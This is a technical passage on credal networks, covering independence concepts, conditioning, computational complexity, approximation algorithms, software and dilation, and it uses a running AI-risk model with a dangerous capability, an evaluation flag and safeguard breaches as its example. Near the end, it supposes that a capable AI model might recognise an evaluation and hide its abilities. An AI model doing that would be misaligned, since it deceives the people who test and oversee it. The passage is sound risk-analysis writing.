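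Antonucci also shows that free mixing makes the result depend on the direction of the arrows. In a Bayesian network, an analyst could replace the arrow from C to E with one from E to C, recalculate the tables and get the same answers. The running example's ranges imply that the evaluation raises a flag with probability 0.105 to 0.62, that a flagged model has the capability with probability 0.25 to 0.96, and that an unflagged one has it with probability 0.012 to 0.43. But an analyst who enters these three intervals in the reversed network gets a range of 0.037 to 0.76 for P(C), instead of the original 0.1 to 0.6. Each interval is correct, but their endpoints come from different corners and cannot all hold at once.

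### Keeping values together

The remedy is to specify linked values jointly. In an *extensive* specification, the analyst lists whole conditional probability tables for a node instead of a credal set for each row. Antonucci gives an example with one parent and two children, all yes-or-no variables. With separate intervals for all five rows, the network has 32 combinations of interval endpoints. If the analyst allows two complete tables for each child and keeps two possible distributions for the parent, there are 8 combinations.

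The two experts' opinions link the table for B to the table for H, so extensive tables, which link only the rows of one node, cannot represent them. Antonucci's more general method adds a control node, here a variable D for which expert is right, with arrows to both B and H. If D is Expert 1, the tables contain 0.05 and 0.3, and if D is Expert 2, they contain 0.5 and 0.02. The analyst has no view about which expert is right, so D has a vacuous credal set. Its two extreme points are certainty in one expert and certainty in the other, and the bounds on harm become 0.010 and 0.015. The enlarged network is separately specified, so the theorem about corners and the existing algorithms apply to it without change.

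Joint specification takes more work and more computation. Each expert has to fill in all the linked tables, instead of only the rows they know best. Lists of tables can also be very long. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents has eight rows, and reproducing eight separate intervals as a list would take 256 tables. A control node creates loops in the graph (from D to B to H, and from D straight to H), which generally makes the bounds harder to compute. The analyst also can no longer revise one table alone, because new evidence about breaches may discredit the harm figure that was given with the breach figure.

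The narrower bounds also depend on the strong assumption that one expert is right about everything. If Expert 2 is right about the safeguards and Expert 1 about the people who beat them, the risk is 0.15, which the joint model excludes. Da Rocha and Cozman favour separate specification partly because it takes the largest possible set and so adds no such constraint. Whether to link two inputs should depend on why the experts disagree. Here each expert's two figures follow from a single theory of who gets through, so linking them is reasonable. If an expert had instead taken the breach figure from test logs and guessed the harm figure, the analyst would have no reason to link them.

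### What independence means for a set

In a Bayesian network, B is independent of C if learning C leaves the probability of B unchanged. For sets of distributions, independence has several possible definitions, three of which are common in work on credal networks.

| Concept | What it asserts about B and C |
|---|---|
| Complete independence | B and C are independent in every distribution in the set. |
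| Strong independence | B and C are independent in every extreme point of the set, but mixtures may make them dependent. |
| Epistemic irrelevance of C to B | Learning C leaves the set of possible probabilities for B unchanged, but may change the probability of B within a single distribution. |

The complete extension assumes complete independence and the strong extension assumes strong independence, but they give the same bounds on probabilities. Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker requirement. De Bock illustrates it with two coins, each of which lands heads with probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Irrelevance allows a distribution that gives probability 3/8 to each mixed result (heads and tails, or tails and heads) and 1/8 each to two heads and two tails. The coins are dependent in this distribution, since the first has a 1/4 chance of heads if the second lands heads and a 3/4 chance if the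 second lands tails. Irrelevance allows this because both values are within the permitted range, so learning the second result does not change what the analyst can say about the first.

The extra distributions can widen the bounds. Under strong independence, the probability that the two coins match has a lower bound of 3/8, reached when one coin has a 1/4 chance of heads and the other 3/4. Under irrelevance the lower bound is 1/4, which the dependent distribution reaches. The gap shrinks with narrower intervals. For two variables with ranges of 0.4 to 0.5, *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) gives lower bounds of 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 under irrelevance.

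Irrelevance can never give tighter bounds than strong independence. In any distribution in the complete extension, learning C leaves the probability of B unchanged, and therefore within its range. Every such distribution satisfies irrelevance, so the irrelevance set contains the complete extension, and the lowest value over the irrelevance set cannot be higher than the lowest value over the complete extension.

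The two approaches can give the same bounds, as they do for P(H) in the running example. Harm requires a breach, so the risk is P(B) multiplied by the probability of harm after a breach. Under irrelevance, the probability of the capability can change when the analyst learns of a breach, but only between 0.1 and 0.6, and the upper bound of 0.094 already uses 0.6. The missing arrow between C and B was a doubtful assumption, but the bounds on harm stay the same without it as long as the breach probability is between 0.05 and 0.5 both with and without the capability.

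Strong independence and irrelevance can give different bounds once evidence is observed. Mauá and colleagues construct a network in which a hidden variable influences two others, and a fallible instrument reads one of the two. After a particular reading, the lower probability that the unread variable is 0 is 4/7 under strong independence and 13/28 under irrelevance, so only strong independence supports the conclusion that 0 is more likely than not. The bounds differ because the network specifies the instrument's error rate only as a range. Under strong independence, the rate must be the same whatever the value of the unread variable, while under irrelevance it can vary with that value in the least favourable way.

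Strong independence preserves the usual way of reading a graph. In a Bayesian network, a rule called *d-separation* identifies independent variables by checking whether the observed variables block every path between them. Cozman proves that this rule also holds for the strong extension if all combinations of values have positive probability. The rule can fail for epistemic independence, which is irrelevance in both directions. For the chain W → X → Y → Z, Cozman constructs a set of distributions that satisfies the Markov condition under epistemic independence, but once X is known, learning W changes the lower probability of Z from about 0.374 to 0.38. The largest such set for this chain has more than six million extreme points, compared with 128 for the strong extension.

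De Bock describes a separation rule specific to irrelevance in one direction, under which the direction of an arrow matters. In a chain from smoking to lung cancer to a test result, smoking is irrelevant to the test once the doctor knows whether the patient has cancer, but the test may still be relevant to smoking. De Bock regards this as an advantage because people who draw such graphs care which way the arrows point.

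Strong independence is the natural choice when analysts believe the independences in their graph and doubt only the probabilities. But modellers often leave out an arrow for convenience, even though they know the variables may be slightly related. De Bock recommends irrelevance here because it allows mild dependence within limits set by the local intervals.

### Evidence with a lower probability of zero

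Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the evidence, so it fails for any distribution that gives the evidence zero probability. Such distributions are common in models of rare risks. If red-team testers have never beaten the safeguards, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a breach a lower probability of 0. Suppose the analyst therefore widens the range for B to [0, 0.5], serious harm then occurs, and she wants to know whether the AI model had the dangerous capability.

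The breach probability P(B) cancels out of the calculation whenever it is positive, and the probability of the capability given harm lies between 0.1 and 0.998. The lower bound comes from P(C) = 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.02 with or without the capability. The upper bound comes from P(C) = 0.6 and a harm probability of 0.3 with the capability and 0.001 without it. If P(B) is 0, the calculation gives 0/0.

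Under *regular conditioning*, the analyst drops the distributions that give the evidence probability zero and applies Bayes' rule to the rest, which leaves the interval at 0.1 to 0.998. Mauá and Cozman adopt this rule, and their theorem still holds, with each bound coming from a corner that gives the evidence positive probability. Under *natural conditioning*, which comes from Walley's theory, the result is vacuous whenever the evidence's lower probability is zero, so here the interval runs from 0 to 1.

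Natural conditioning makes some sense on the betting interpretation, because someone who would pay nothing for a ticket on serious harm has not committed to any bets that depend on harm having happened. For a risk model it seems too cautious. If the lower end for B were one in a million instead of 0, both rules would give 0.1 to 0.998, and few analysts intend a meaningful distinction between one in a million and 0. The harm also rules out the hypothesis that misusers never get through, so there is little reason to base the answer on that hypothesis.

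If every distribution in the set gives the evidence probability zero, regular conditioning has no distributions left to update. De Bock avoids dividing by zero by treating conditional probabilities as basic quantities instead of deriving them from the joint distribution. The table entry for harm after a breach then keeps its meaning even if P(B) is exactly 0. But this does not help with serious harm that occurs while the safeguards hold, which has probability zero in all 64 corners of the running example. The tables do not determine how likely the capability is after such harm, and an analyst who observed it would have to replace the zero in the table for H.

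## What it costs to compute the bounds

A computer can try all 64 combinations of endpoints in the four-variable network almost instantly, but this brute-force method soon becomes too slow as models grow. Ten yes-or-no variables that each have three yes-or-no parents need eight table rows apiece. If every row holds an interval, there are 80 intervals and 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. At a billion combinations per second, trying them all would take 38 million years. Variables with more values increase the number of combinations further, as with the four three-valued variables that had 3³⁰ combinations.

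Each bound comes from one combination, and a good algorithm may find it without trying the rest. How much work an algorithm can save depends mainly on the shape of the graph and how many values the variables can take.

### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows, in the worst case, with the size of the input. One such question is whether the upper probability of harm exceeds 1 in 100. An algorithm that answers this question for any threshold can also be used to find the upper probability itself. Running it 20 times, and halving the remaining range each time, locates the upper probability to within one in a million.

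P contains the questions that a computer can settle in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take a long search. For example, checking a school timetable for clashes is easier than drawing one up. PP contains counting questions, which ask whether more than half of a huge collection of possibilities pass a polynomial-time test.

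An oracle is an imaginary device that solves any problem in a given class in one step. The class NP^PP contains the problems that an NP-style search could solve with an oracle for PP. A problem is *hard* for a class if a computer can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. On the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

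Computing a probability in a Bayesian network means adding up the joint probabilities of all the cases in which the event happens, which is a form of counting. A credal network also requires a search for the best corner, with one such count for every corner considered. The results that Mauá and Cozman collect for strong independence and separately specified networks reflect this difference. In the table below, an undirected cycle is a loop that appears when one ignores the arrows' directions, and a graph without any is a *polytree*. *Treewidth* measures how far a graph is from being a tree.

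| Graph and variables | Bayesian network | Credal network |
|---|---|---|
| Polytree, yes-or-no variables | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree, variables with more than two values | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Treewidth below a fixed limit | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Any graph | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

Mauá and colleagues prove that computing the bounds is hard even in trees once variables can take three values. A few special cases are easier. For a chain of hidden states observed through unreliable readings, computing the bounds on the latest state takes polynomial time. The difficulty also depends on the independence concept. De Bock reports a polynomial algorithm for trees under epistemic irrelevance, although Mauá and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it extends to polytrees. Epistemic irrelevance never gives tighter bounds than strong independence, so this algorithm also quickly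 gives safe, though sometimes loose, bounds for trees under strong independence.

### What this means for a risk model

The four-variable network is a polytree with yes-or-no variables, so it belongs in the easiest row of the table. Most realistic risk models belong in harder rows. Shared causes create loops, as in Portinale and Bobbio's controller, where two power supplies both have arrows to the same processors. Even in a tree, a scale of harm with the values "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic" is enough to make the problem hard in the worst case. In a typical model, each node has a few parents and the graph is fairly close to a tree, so ordinary Bayesian inference is fast, but the time needed to compute exact credal bounds may grow exponentially.

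These are worst-case results, however, and the search covers only the rows that hold sets. A model with a hundred exact rows and ten intervals has 1,024 combinations, which brute force can handle easily. The position of the intervals also matters. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) shows that a yes-or-no network with loops is essentially as easy to compute as a Bayesian network of the same shape if the looped parts contain only exact probabilities and the parts themselves fit together as a polytree. An engineer who has good failure data for the shared power supplies and doubts only about a separate human error could therefore get exact bounds with little computation. AI risk models can benefit from this less, because their shared causes, such as the capability of the AI model, are often the most uncertain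 inputs.

### The 2U algorithm

The polynomial-time result for yes-or-no polytrees comes from the 2U algorithm, which Fagiuoli and Zaffalon published in 1998. A standard method for Bayesian networks passes numerical messages between neighbouring nodes to summarise what one part of the graph implies for the next. 2U adapts this method by using intervals as the messages.

Suppose the evaluation has flagged the AI model, and the analyst wants bounds on the probability of serious harm if the developer releases it unchanged. With the ranges from the previous section, the algorithm works as follows.

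1. **From E to C.** The message is the ratio between the probability of a flag with the capability and without it. The lowest ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the highest is 0.9/0.05 = 18.
2. **From C to H.** The algorithm multiplies the prior odds of the capability by this ratio. A prior of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. A prior of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2, which become 27 to 1, or about 0.964.
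3. **From B to H.** The flag says nothing about the safeguards, so the message is the original interval, 0.05 to 0.5.
4. **At H.** The algorithm tries the ends of both incoming intervals with the ends of H's own intervals. The lowest result is 0.05 × (0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.001), or about 0.0003. The highest is 0.5 × (0.964 × 0.3 + 0.036 × 0.02), or about 0.145.

The probability of harm after a flag is therefore between about 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 7. These bounds are exact.

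The method needs yes-or-no variables and a graph without loops. When a variable has only two values, each message is a single number, so the method only has to track the two ends of an interval of possible messages. With three values, a message takes two numbers, and the set of possible messages can gain new corners at every step. In a graph without loops, the messages arriving at a node come from separate parts of the network, so no input affects two of them, and any end of one message's interval can occur together with any end of another's.

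*Loopy 2U* applies the same formulas to graphs with loops and recomputes the messages until they settle. The resulting bounds can be much too wide, as in the previous section's example of the two misuse experts. In that network, a control node D represents which expert is right and has arrows to both B and H. The message from B to H runs from 0.05 to 0.5, and the message from D to H runs from 0 to 1. Combining the endpoints of these ranges freely gives a risk of 0.001 to 0.15, although the exact bounds are 0.010 and 0.015. Both messages depend on D, but the formulas treat them as unrelated, so the calculation loses the link that the control node was meant to preserve.

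In *Generalized Loopy 2U*, Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues extend the method to variables with more than two values by proving that any credal network has an equivalent form with only yes-or-no variables. Another variant, IPE, cuts arrows until the graph is a polytree that 2U can process.

Message passing also handles overlapping information poorly. *Logical Credal Networks* (Qian, Marinescu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the probability of a is 0.2 to 0.3, and the probability of b is 0.6 to 0.7 with a and 0.1 to 0.2 without it. Together these imply a probability of 0.2 to 0.35 for b. A separate source puts the overall probability of b at 0.3 to 0.4. Risk analysts face this situation whenever they have both an incident rate and a causal account of the incidents. The second source raises the lower bound on b to 0.3 and excludes many combinations of the other values, but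 2U cannot include this constraint. Qian and colleagues handle it with a general optimisation over the whole joint distribution, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of propositions.

### Variable elimination with sets of tables

For other graphs, a common exact method extends *variable elimination*. In a Bayesian network, this algorithm picks a variable, multiplies all the tables that include it, and sums the product over the variable's values. The result is a table without that variable, and the algorithm then repeats these steps for the next variable. The time and memory needed depend on the size of the largest table created, which stays manageable if the graph's treewidth is low.

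In a credal network, each table becomes a list of tables, one for each choice of extreme points. Multiplying two lists of 100 tables gives a list of 10,000, so the algorithm has to discard tables as it goes. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) does this by tracking pairs. One member is used to compute the probability that the evidence occurs without the event of interest, and the other is used to compute the probability that both occur. For an upper bound, the first should be small and the second large. The algorithm can drop any pair that another pair matches or beats on both counts.

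The upper probability that a flagged model has the capability is a simple case. With three relevant intervals, there are eight pairs:

| Prior for C | P(flag, no capability) | P(flag, capability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 or 0.08 | 0.54 or 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 or 0.18 | 0.09 or 0.06 |

The pair (0.02, 0.54) has the lowest first number and the highest second number, so the algorithm can drop the other seven. The upper probability is 0.54/0.56, or about 0.964. In a larger network the members of a pair are whole tables, and the algorithm can drop a pair only if another is at least as good in every entry. This makes pruning less effective, and in the worst case the lists still grow exponentially. According to Mauá and Cozman, they usually stay short enough for the algorithm to finish within reasonable time and memory.

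Mauá and colleagues also turned this method into the first approximation scheme for credal networks with a guaranteed error bound. It drops a pair if another comes within a small factor, such as 1.01, of matching it in each entry. These factors multiply as the calculation proceeds, so the algorithm sets them small enough to keep the total error below the user's limit. If the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits, the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in the inverse of the permitted error. A relative tolerance also suits rare events, for which a fixed error of 0.01 could be larger than the risk itself.

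The guarantee is less useful than it sounds, because the exponent in the polynomial can be huge. In the limit on the number of surviving pairs, the exponent is twice the number of entries in the table, or 18 for a table over two three-valued variables. With a factor of 1.01, one part of the formula alone contributes 101¹⁸, more than 10³⁶. Real lists are far shorter than this limit, but Mauá and Cozman note that the approximate version takes about as long in practice as the exact one.

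### Optimising the probabilities directly

Another approach is to treat every uncertain table entry as an unknown and use a general-purpose solver to maximise the risk. The formula for P(H) in the four-variable network is *multilinear*, meaning a sum of products in which no unknown is multiplied by itself. Larger networks produce too many products to write out, so the analyst first applies variable elimination to the symbols. *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming* (de Campos and Cozman, 2007) gives a six-variable example in which the direct formula has 16 products of six unknowns each. After elimination there are 22 products, but each has at most three unknowns.

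Multilinear programming can use an expert's statements directly as constraints, including comparisons such as "at least twice as likely". Variable elimination instead requires a list of extreme points, and converting constraints into such a list can take a great deal of computation. Mauá and colleagues cite an eight-dimensional set with 729 constraints that may have from 5,000 to 12 billion extreme points. However, multilinear solvers are slow and prone to numerical errors.

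De Campos and Cozman therefore convert the problem into an integer program, for which much better solvers exist. Since each bound occurs at extreme points, they give every extreme point a switch b that is either 0 or 1. The formula then contains products of a switch and an unknown r between 0 and 1. A new unknown t can replace each product if it satisfies 0 ≤ t ≤ b and r − 1 + b ≤ t ≤ r. These conditions contain no products, and they force t to equal 0 when b = 0 and r when b = 1.

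Tests of the method used 20 random polytrees with three-valued variables and at most three extreme points per credal set. The ten networks with 50 nodes took between 0.2 and 60 seconds, and the ten with 100 nodes took between 0.5 seconds and 18 minutes. Only 15 to 28 nodes in each network were relevant to the query, so the solver could ignore the rest. The number of relevant nodes predicted running time poorly, since the fastest and slowest 50-node networks both had 15.

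Graphs with loops were much harder. A densely connected network of ten yes-or-no variables needed 120 switches, and a well-known medical monitoring network with 37 variables needed at least 161. De Campos and Cozman judged both too large to solve exactly. Computers and solvers have improved since 2007, but Mauá and Cozman found in 2020 that integer programming still performed worse than specialised methods such as variable elimination.

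### Bounds that are too narrow or too wide

If exact methods take too long, the analyst has to use an approximation. An *inner approximation* lies inside the exact interval, so its upper bound may be too low. An *outer approximation* contains the exact interval, so its upper bound may be too high. For a safety decision, an upper bound that is too low is usually worse, because a regulator may approve a system whose risk could exceed the reported maximum.

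The most popular inner method optimises one node at a time. In *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making*, Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues (2015) point out that fixing every table but one reduces the problem to a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Their algorithm, ApproxLP, starts from any network in the set, finds the best values for one node, keeps them, and moves on to the next until no change improves the result. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary Bayesian network calculation. The result is exact if only one node has an imprecise table, according to *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018).

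With several imprecise nodes, the search can stop before it finds the highest probability. Suppose two operators independently choose between two radio channels, and interference occurs if they choose the same one. Each picks channel 1 with probability 0.2 to 0.9. If the search starts with both probabilities at 0.3, it lowers the first to 0.2 and then the second to 0.2, where interference has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Raising either probability alone makes interference less likely, so the search stops and reports 0.68 as the upper bound. That risk is possible under the analyst's assumptions, but with both probabilities at 0.9, it rises to 0.82. Repeating the search from several starting points makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

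Tessem's A/R algorithm computes outer approximations on polytrees by passing interval messages, even if the variables have more than two values. An interval for each value describes a larger set than the original, as with the expert who judged partial success at least twice as likely as full success, so the bounds widen with each message. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* introduced an improved version, A/R+, which combines the actual extreme points at each node and then converts the result back to intervals. On random networks with three or four values per variable, the mean relative error in an upper probability was 15% to 38% for A/R and 1% to 4% for A/R+.

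| Method | Graphs it accepts | Result compared with the exact bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2U | Polytrees with yes-or-no variables | Exact |
| Credal variable elimination | Any, if the lists stay short | Exact |
| Multilinear or integer programming | Any, if the solver finishes | Exact |
| ApproxLP | Any | Exact or too narrow |
| A/R and A/R+ | Polytrees | Exact or too wide |
| Loopy 2U | Any with yes-or-no variables | No guarantee in either direction |

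Running an inner and an outer method together brackets the exact answer. In one test on a polytree with up to 3⁵⁰ combinations of extreme points, the inner bound was within 0.2% of the exact upper probability and the outer bound within 1.5%. A bracket this narrow would be enough for many decisions.

The two approximations can also speed up an exact search. A *branch-and-bound* algorithm fixes the extreme point in one table row at a time and computes an outer bound for each option. If that bound is below the best risk already found, the algorithm discards the option and every combination it contains. In the same test, this search reached the exact answer after examining 4,634 combinations. For another variable in the same graph, average times ranged from about one second for 2²¹ combinations to almost ten minutes for 2³⁵. A problem with 3²¹ combinations took 17 seconds with A/R+ as the outer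 bound and 395 seconds with the weaker A/R.

Later tests cover more graphs. Cabañas and Antonucci (2021), in *CREPO*, published 378 random credal networks with exact answers for comparing algorithms. They used them to test ApproxLP and a new shortcut for variable elimination. When a list of extreme points exceeds a fixed limit, the shortcut repeatedly replaces the two closest points with their midpoint until the list is within the limit. The midpoints lie inside the original set, so this is also an inner approximation.

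| Method | Root-mean-square error | Speed compared with exact elimination |
|---|---|---|
| ApproxLP | 0.0058 | 32 times faster |
| Elimination with at most 10 points | 0.0011 | 87 times faster |
| Elimination with at most 5 points | 0.0045 | 147 times faster |

These errors are averages over test networks with at most ten nodes, whose probabilities are drawn evenly from all possible distributions. Catastrophes are much rarer than the events in these networks. An error of 0.0058 is only about 6% of the upper bound of 0.094 in the four-variable network, but it is 40 times the lower bound of 0.000145. We can't tell from these averages whether the methods are equally accurate for rare events.

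### Belief functions as a shortcut

Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, looked for outer bounds that are quick to compute using Dempster-Shafer theory, which assigns weight to sets of values as well as to single values. They studied chains, in which each variable has an arrow only to the next. Exact bounds are easy to compute for chains, so they could measure how much wider the outer bounds were.

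Sangalli and colleagues' method converts the intervals for the first variable into weights on sets of values, uses a formula to obtain intervals for the second variable, and repeats this along the chain. If the intervals don't correspond to suitable weights, the method first widens them slightly. For a chain of k variables with n values each, the amount of computation grows only as kn³, and they prove that the resulting bounds always contain the exact ones.

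In one of their examples, someone draws a ball from an urn and tosses a coin that depends on the ball's colour. The analyst knows only ranges for the number of balls of each colour and for each coin's probability of heads. The exact lower probability of heads is 0.328, but the shortcut gives 0.253. It is lower because its formula multiplies the coins' lower probabilities when weight belongs to a set of colours. If some weight belongs to "red or green", and the coins for these colours land heads with probability at least 0.8 and 0.6, the worst case is 0.6, but the formula uses 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

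The intervals become less accurate as the number of values per variable grows. After one step, they were on average 19% wider than the exact ones for yes-or-no variables and 60% wider for variables with eight values. A slower version, which solves a linear program for each bound, reduced the 60% to 32%. Over longer chains, the intervals settled at about 40% wider than the exact ones for yes-or-no variables, and at five values they were already twice as wide. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be practical, with yes-or-no chains and the slower version as the main exceptions. It is still unknown whether these exceptions would hold in graphs with branches and loops, where a shortcut would be most useful.

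Analysts can also avoid the hard cases by changing the type of model. *Tractable inference in credal sentential decision diagrams* uses logical circuits with sets of probabilities at some of their gates, and computes bounds for these circuits in polynomial time. The analyst then has to express the model as a circuit instead of a graph of causes.

### Software

Few software tools support credal networks. One is CREMA, a Java library from the Swiss institute IDSIA, which includes exact variable elimination and ApproxLP. It accepts credal sets as lists of extreme points or as constraints, and can convert between the two. Cabañas and Antonucci provide a Python tool that connects CREMA to their test networks.

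pyAgrum, a Python library for graphical models, is easier to combine with other software. An analyst can enter one Bayesian network with the lower probabilities and another with the upper ones, or supply counts and let the library apply the imprecise Dirichlet model. The strength s of that model is 0 by default, which produces single probabilities, so an analyst who forgets to set it gets an ordinary Bayesian network. The documentation, pyAgrum's *Credal Network*, as it stood in August 2026, lists only two inference methods, loopy propagation and Monte Carlo sampling, and neither guarantees exact bounds. It also warns that the library's approximate conversion to yes-or-no variables can cause "huge imprecision", and still marks the functions for entering extreme points directly as experimental.

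Monte Carlo sampling tries networks from the set at random and records the lowest and highest results, so it gives an inner approximation. In the four-variable network, the upper bound on harm depends on four intervals, so a random corner has a 1 in 16 chance of attaining it. With 80 relevant intervals, the chance of drawing the right corner is practically zero, although other corners may come close. Sampling can stop once the bounds have hardly changed for a while, but they may still not be exact.

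Ordinary Bayesian network software can also compute the bounds if it can search for the most probable values of chosen variables. For each table, the analyst adds a parent whose values represent the possible choices of extreme points, all with equal probability. The setting of these added parents that makes the event most probable identifies the corner that gives the upper bound. For a model with only a dozen or so intervals, a short script that loops over all the corners is simpler, and its bounds are exact.

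## Why bounds widen, when they become vacuous, and what narrows them

A regulator may learn very little even from exact bounds, and people who call bounds too wide may mean different things. A vacuous interval runs from 0 to 1 and excludes nothing. Some intervals exclude a little but are still wide in absolute terms, such as the interval from 0.25 to 0.96 for the probability that a flagged model has the dangerous capability. Others are narrow in absolute terms but span orders of magnitude. In the running example, the bounds on the probability of serious harm (0.000145 and 0.094) differ by less than 0.1, but the upper bound is almost 650 times the lower.

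Absolute width matters most for questions such as whether a model is more likely than not to have the capability. The ratio matters more for rare disasters, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. If serious harm would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is between about $1.5 million and $940 million.

A vacuous input can still produce an informative output. Suppose the analyst knows nothing about C but trusts the original exact figures for everything else. The probability of harm is then at least 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 and at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. These bounds differ by a factor of ten because the table for H limits how much the capability can affect the probability of harm.

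### Chains of uncertain steps

Many risk models describe a catastrophe as a series of steps that must all succeed. The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the steps' probabilities, each given the steps before it, so the ratios between upper and lower bounds multiply too. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a probability of 0.1 to 0.3. The attack succeeds with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 to 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, so a factor of three at each step becomes a factor of 243. With ten such steps, the factor would be about 59,000. But the absolute width shrinks, from 0.2 for one step to 0.0024 for five.

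The factor of 650 in the running example arises in the same way. The breach probability contributes a factor of 10 (0.05 to 0.5), and the probability of harm after a breach contributes a factor of 65 (0.0029 to 0.188).

A more detailed model can therefore give less informative bounds. If an analyst splits one step into three and allows a factor of three for each part, she gets a factor of 27 for the whole step, which an expert might have judged directly to within a factor of five. She can keep the direct judgement as an extra constraint, although this links the table rows. Part of the spread may also come from combining input values freely when they belong together, as with the two misuse experts who disagreed about every input but almost agreed about the risk.

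If one step has a lower probability of 0, so does the whole chain. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives a lower probability of 0 to anything that has never happened, so the lower bound on the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe will often be 0, however good the other inputs are. The upper bound can still be useful. For example, widening the range for a breach from [0.05, 0.5] to [0, 0.5] leaves the upper probability of harm at 0.094.

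### Dilation

Analysts expect evidence to narrow an interval, but some observations widen it whatever their result turns out to be. This effect is known as dilation. Suppose someone tosses two coins out of sight. Coin X is fair, and coin Y has a completely unknown bias, so its chance of heads, b, can be anything from 0 to 1. The person then reports only whether the two coins match. The tosses are independent, which gives:

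P(match) = ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½

P(X is heads | match) = ½b / ½ = b

Before the report, the probability that X landed heads was exactly ½. After a report that the coins match, it is b, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. After a report that they differ, it is 1 − b, which has the same range. The analyst therefore knows in advance that either report will replace an exact probability with a vacuous one. Once the coins are known to match, for example, a bet on X is also a bet on Y, and the analyst knows nothing about Y.

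Critics consider dilation a serious defect of imprecise probability. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who uses exact probabilities. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler ask whether someone who foresees dilation should refuse free information, or even pay not to hear it.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in 1993 that an observation can dilate the probability of an event only if the two are dependent in at least one distribution in the set. The event's lowest probability after each result must come from distributions in which the event and that result are negatively correlated, and its highest from distributions in which they are positively correlated. In the coin example, heads on X and a match are negatively correlated if b is below ½, positively correlated if b is above ½, and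 independent if b is ½. Because dilation requires dependence, evidence that the graph separates from an event in a credal network under strong independence cannot dilate that event's probability.

Engineers meet the same effect when they know how often components fail but not whether the failures are related. Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that both fail can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. If the second safeguard fails, the probability that the first has also failed ranges from 0 to 1. If the second holds, it ranges from 0 to 0.11. Both intervals contain the original 0.1, so checking the second safeguard makes the analyst less certain about the first, whatever the result. Pedersen and Wheeler accept dilation as reasonable where the interaction between events is unknown, because it signals a possible dependence.

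They do not accept it for the report on the two coins. They distinguish proper dilation from improper dilation, which results from a set of distributions that fails to represent what the analyst knows. Epistemic irrelevance can hold in only one direction, so they argue that the report can be irrelevant to X even though X is relevant to the report. They support this with a betting game that pays one euro for a correct guess about X whenever the coins match, and costs one euro for a wrong guess. A player who chooses the guess by flipping another fair coin has an expected profit of zero, whatever the bias of Y.

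That argument seems weak, because random guessing is equally safe for a player whose probability runs from 0 to 1. Also, any single distribution that avoids dilation by keeping X at ½ must treat coin Y as fair, and the analyst does not know that it is. Y lands heads if X is heads and the coins match, or if X is tails and they differ. If X stays at ½ after either report, and m is the probability of a match, Y's probability of heads is ½m + ½(1 − m) = ½. Pedersen and Wheeler avoid this conflict by building one set of joint distributions for the effect of the report on X and another for the effect of X on the report. An analyst who wants one network for all questions cannot do this.

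Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed a condition meant to hold exactly when dilation occurs. In *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) showed that the condition can hold without dilation, using a set built from two distributions over four outcomes. In their example, one of the two possible observations changes an event's probability interval from [1/4, 5/8] to [3/11, 5/6], which is not dilation because the lower bound rises. Seidenfeld and Wasserman's results are unaffected.

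Another response is to change the updating rule. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the same imprecise model can dilate under one rule and not under another. It also warns that contraction, in which an interval narrows whatever the observation, should be just as unsettling. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine new updating rules and a ban on sets of probabilities that can dilate. For a risk model, a ban would be hard to defend if the set that dilates accurately records what the analyst knows.

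### Evaluations that dilate and results that go missing

An AI evaluation can widen the bounds on the probability of a capability whether or not it flags the model, an effect called dilation. Suppose an analyst is confident that P(C), the probability that a model has the capability, is exactly 0.3, but doubts the evaluation because a capable model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. She puts the probability of a flag at 0.2 to 0.9 for a capable model and 0.05 to 0.4 for one without the capability. These ranges overlap, so a flag could be evidence for or against the capability. The probability of the capability then ranges from 0.18 to 0.89 after a flag and from 0.04 to 0.36 without one.

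In the running example, the evaluation's ranges (0.6 to 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.2) do not overlap. With these ranges, the same prior of 0.3 becomes 0.56 to 0.89 after a flag and 0.04 to 0.18 without one. The intervals are still wide, but each result now moves the probability in a known direction.

Intervals can also widen because a result is missing. In *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, de Cooman and Zaffalon describe a disease that affects 1% of patients and a test that detects it perfectly. If a patient's result is missing, the probability of disease stays at 0.01 only if positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. If the analyst knows nothing about why results go missing, the probability can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, since it is possible that only negative results go missing, or only positive ones.

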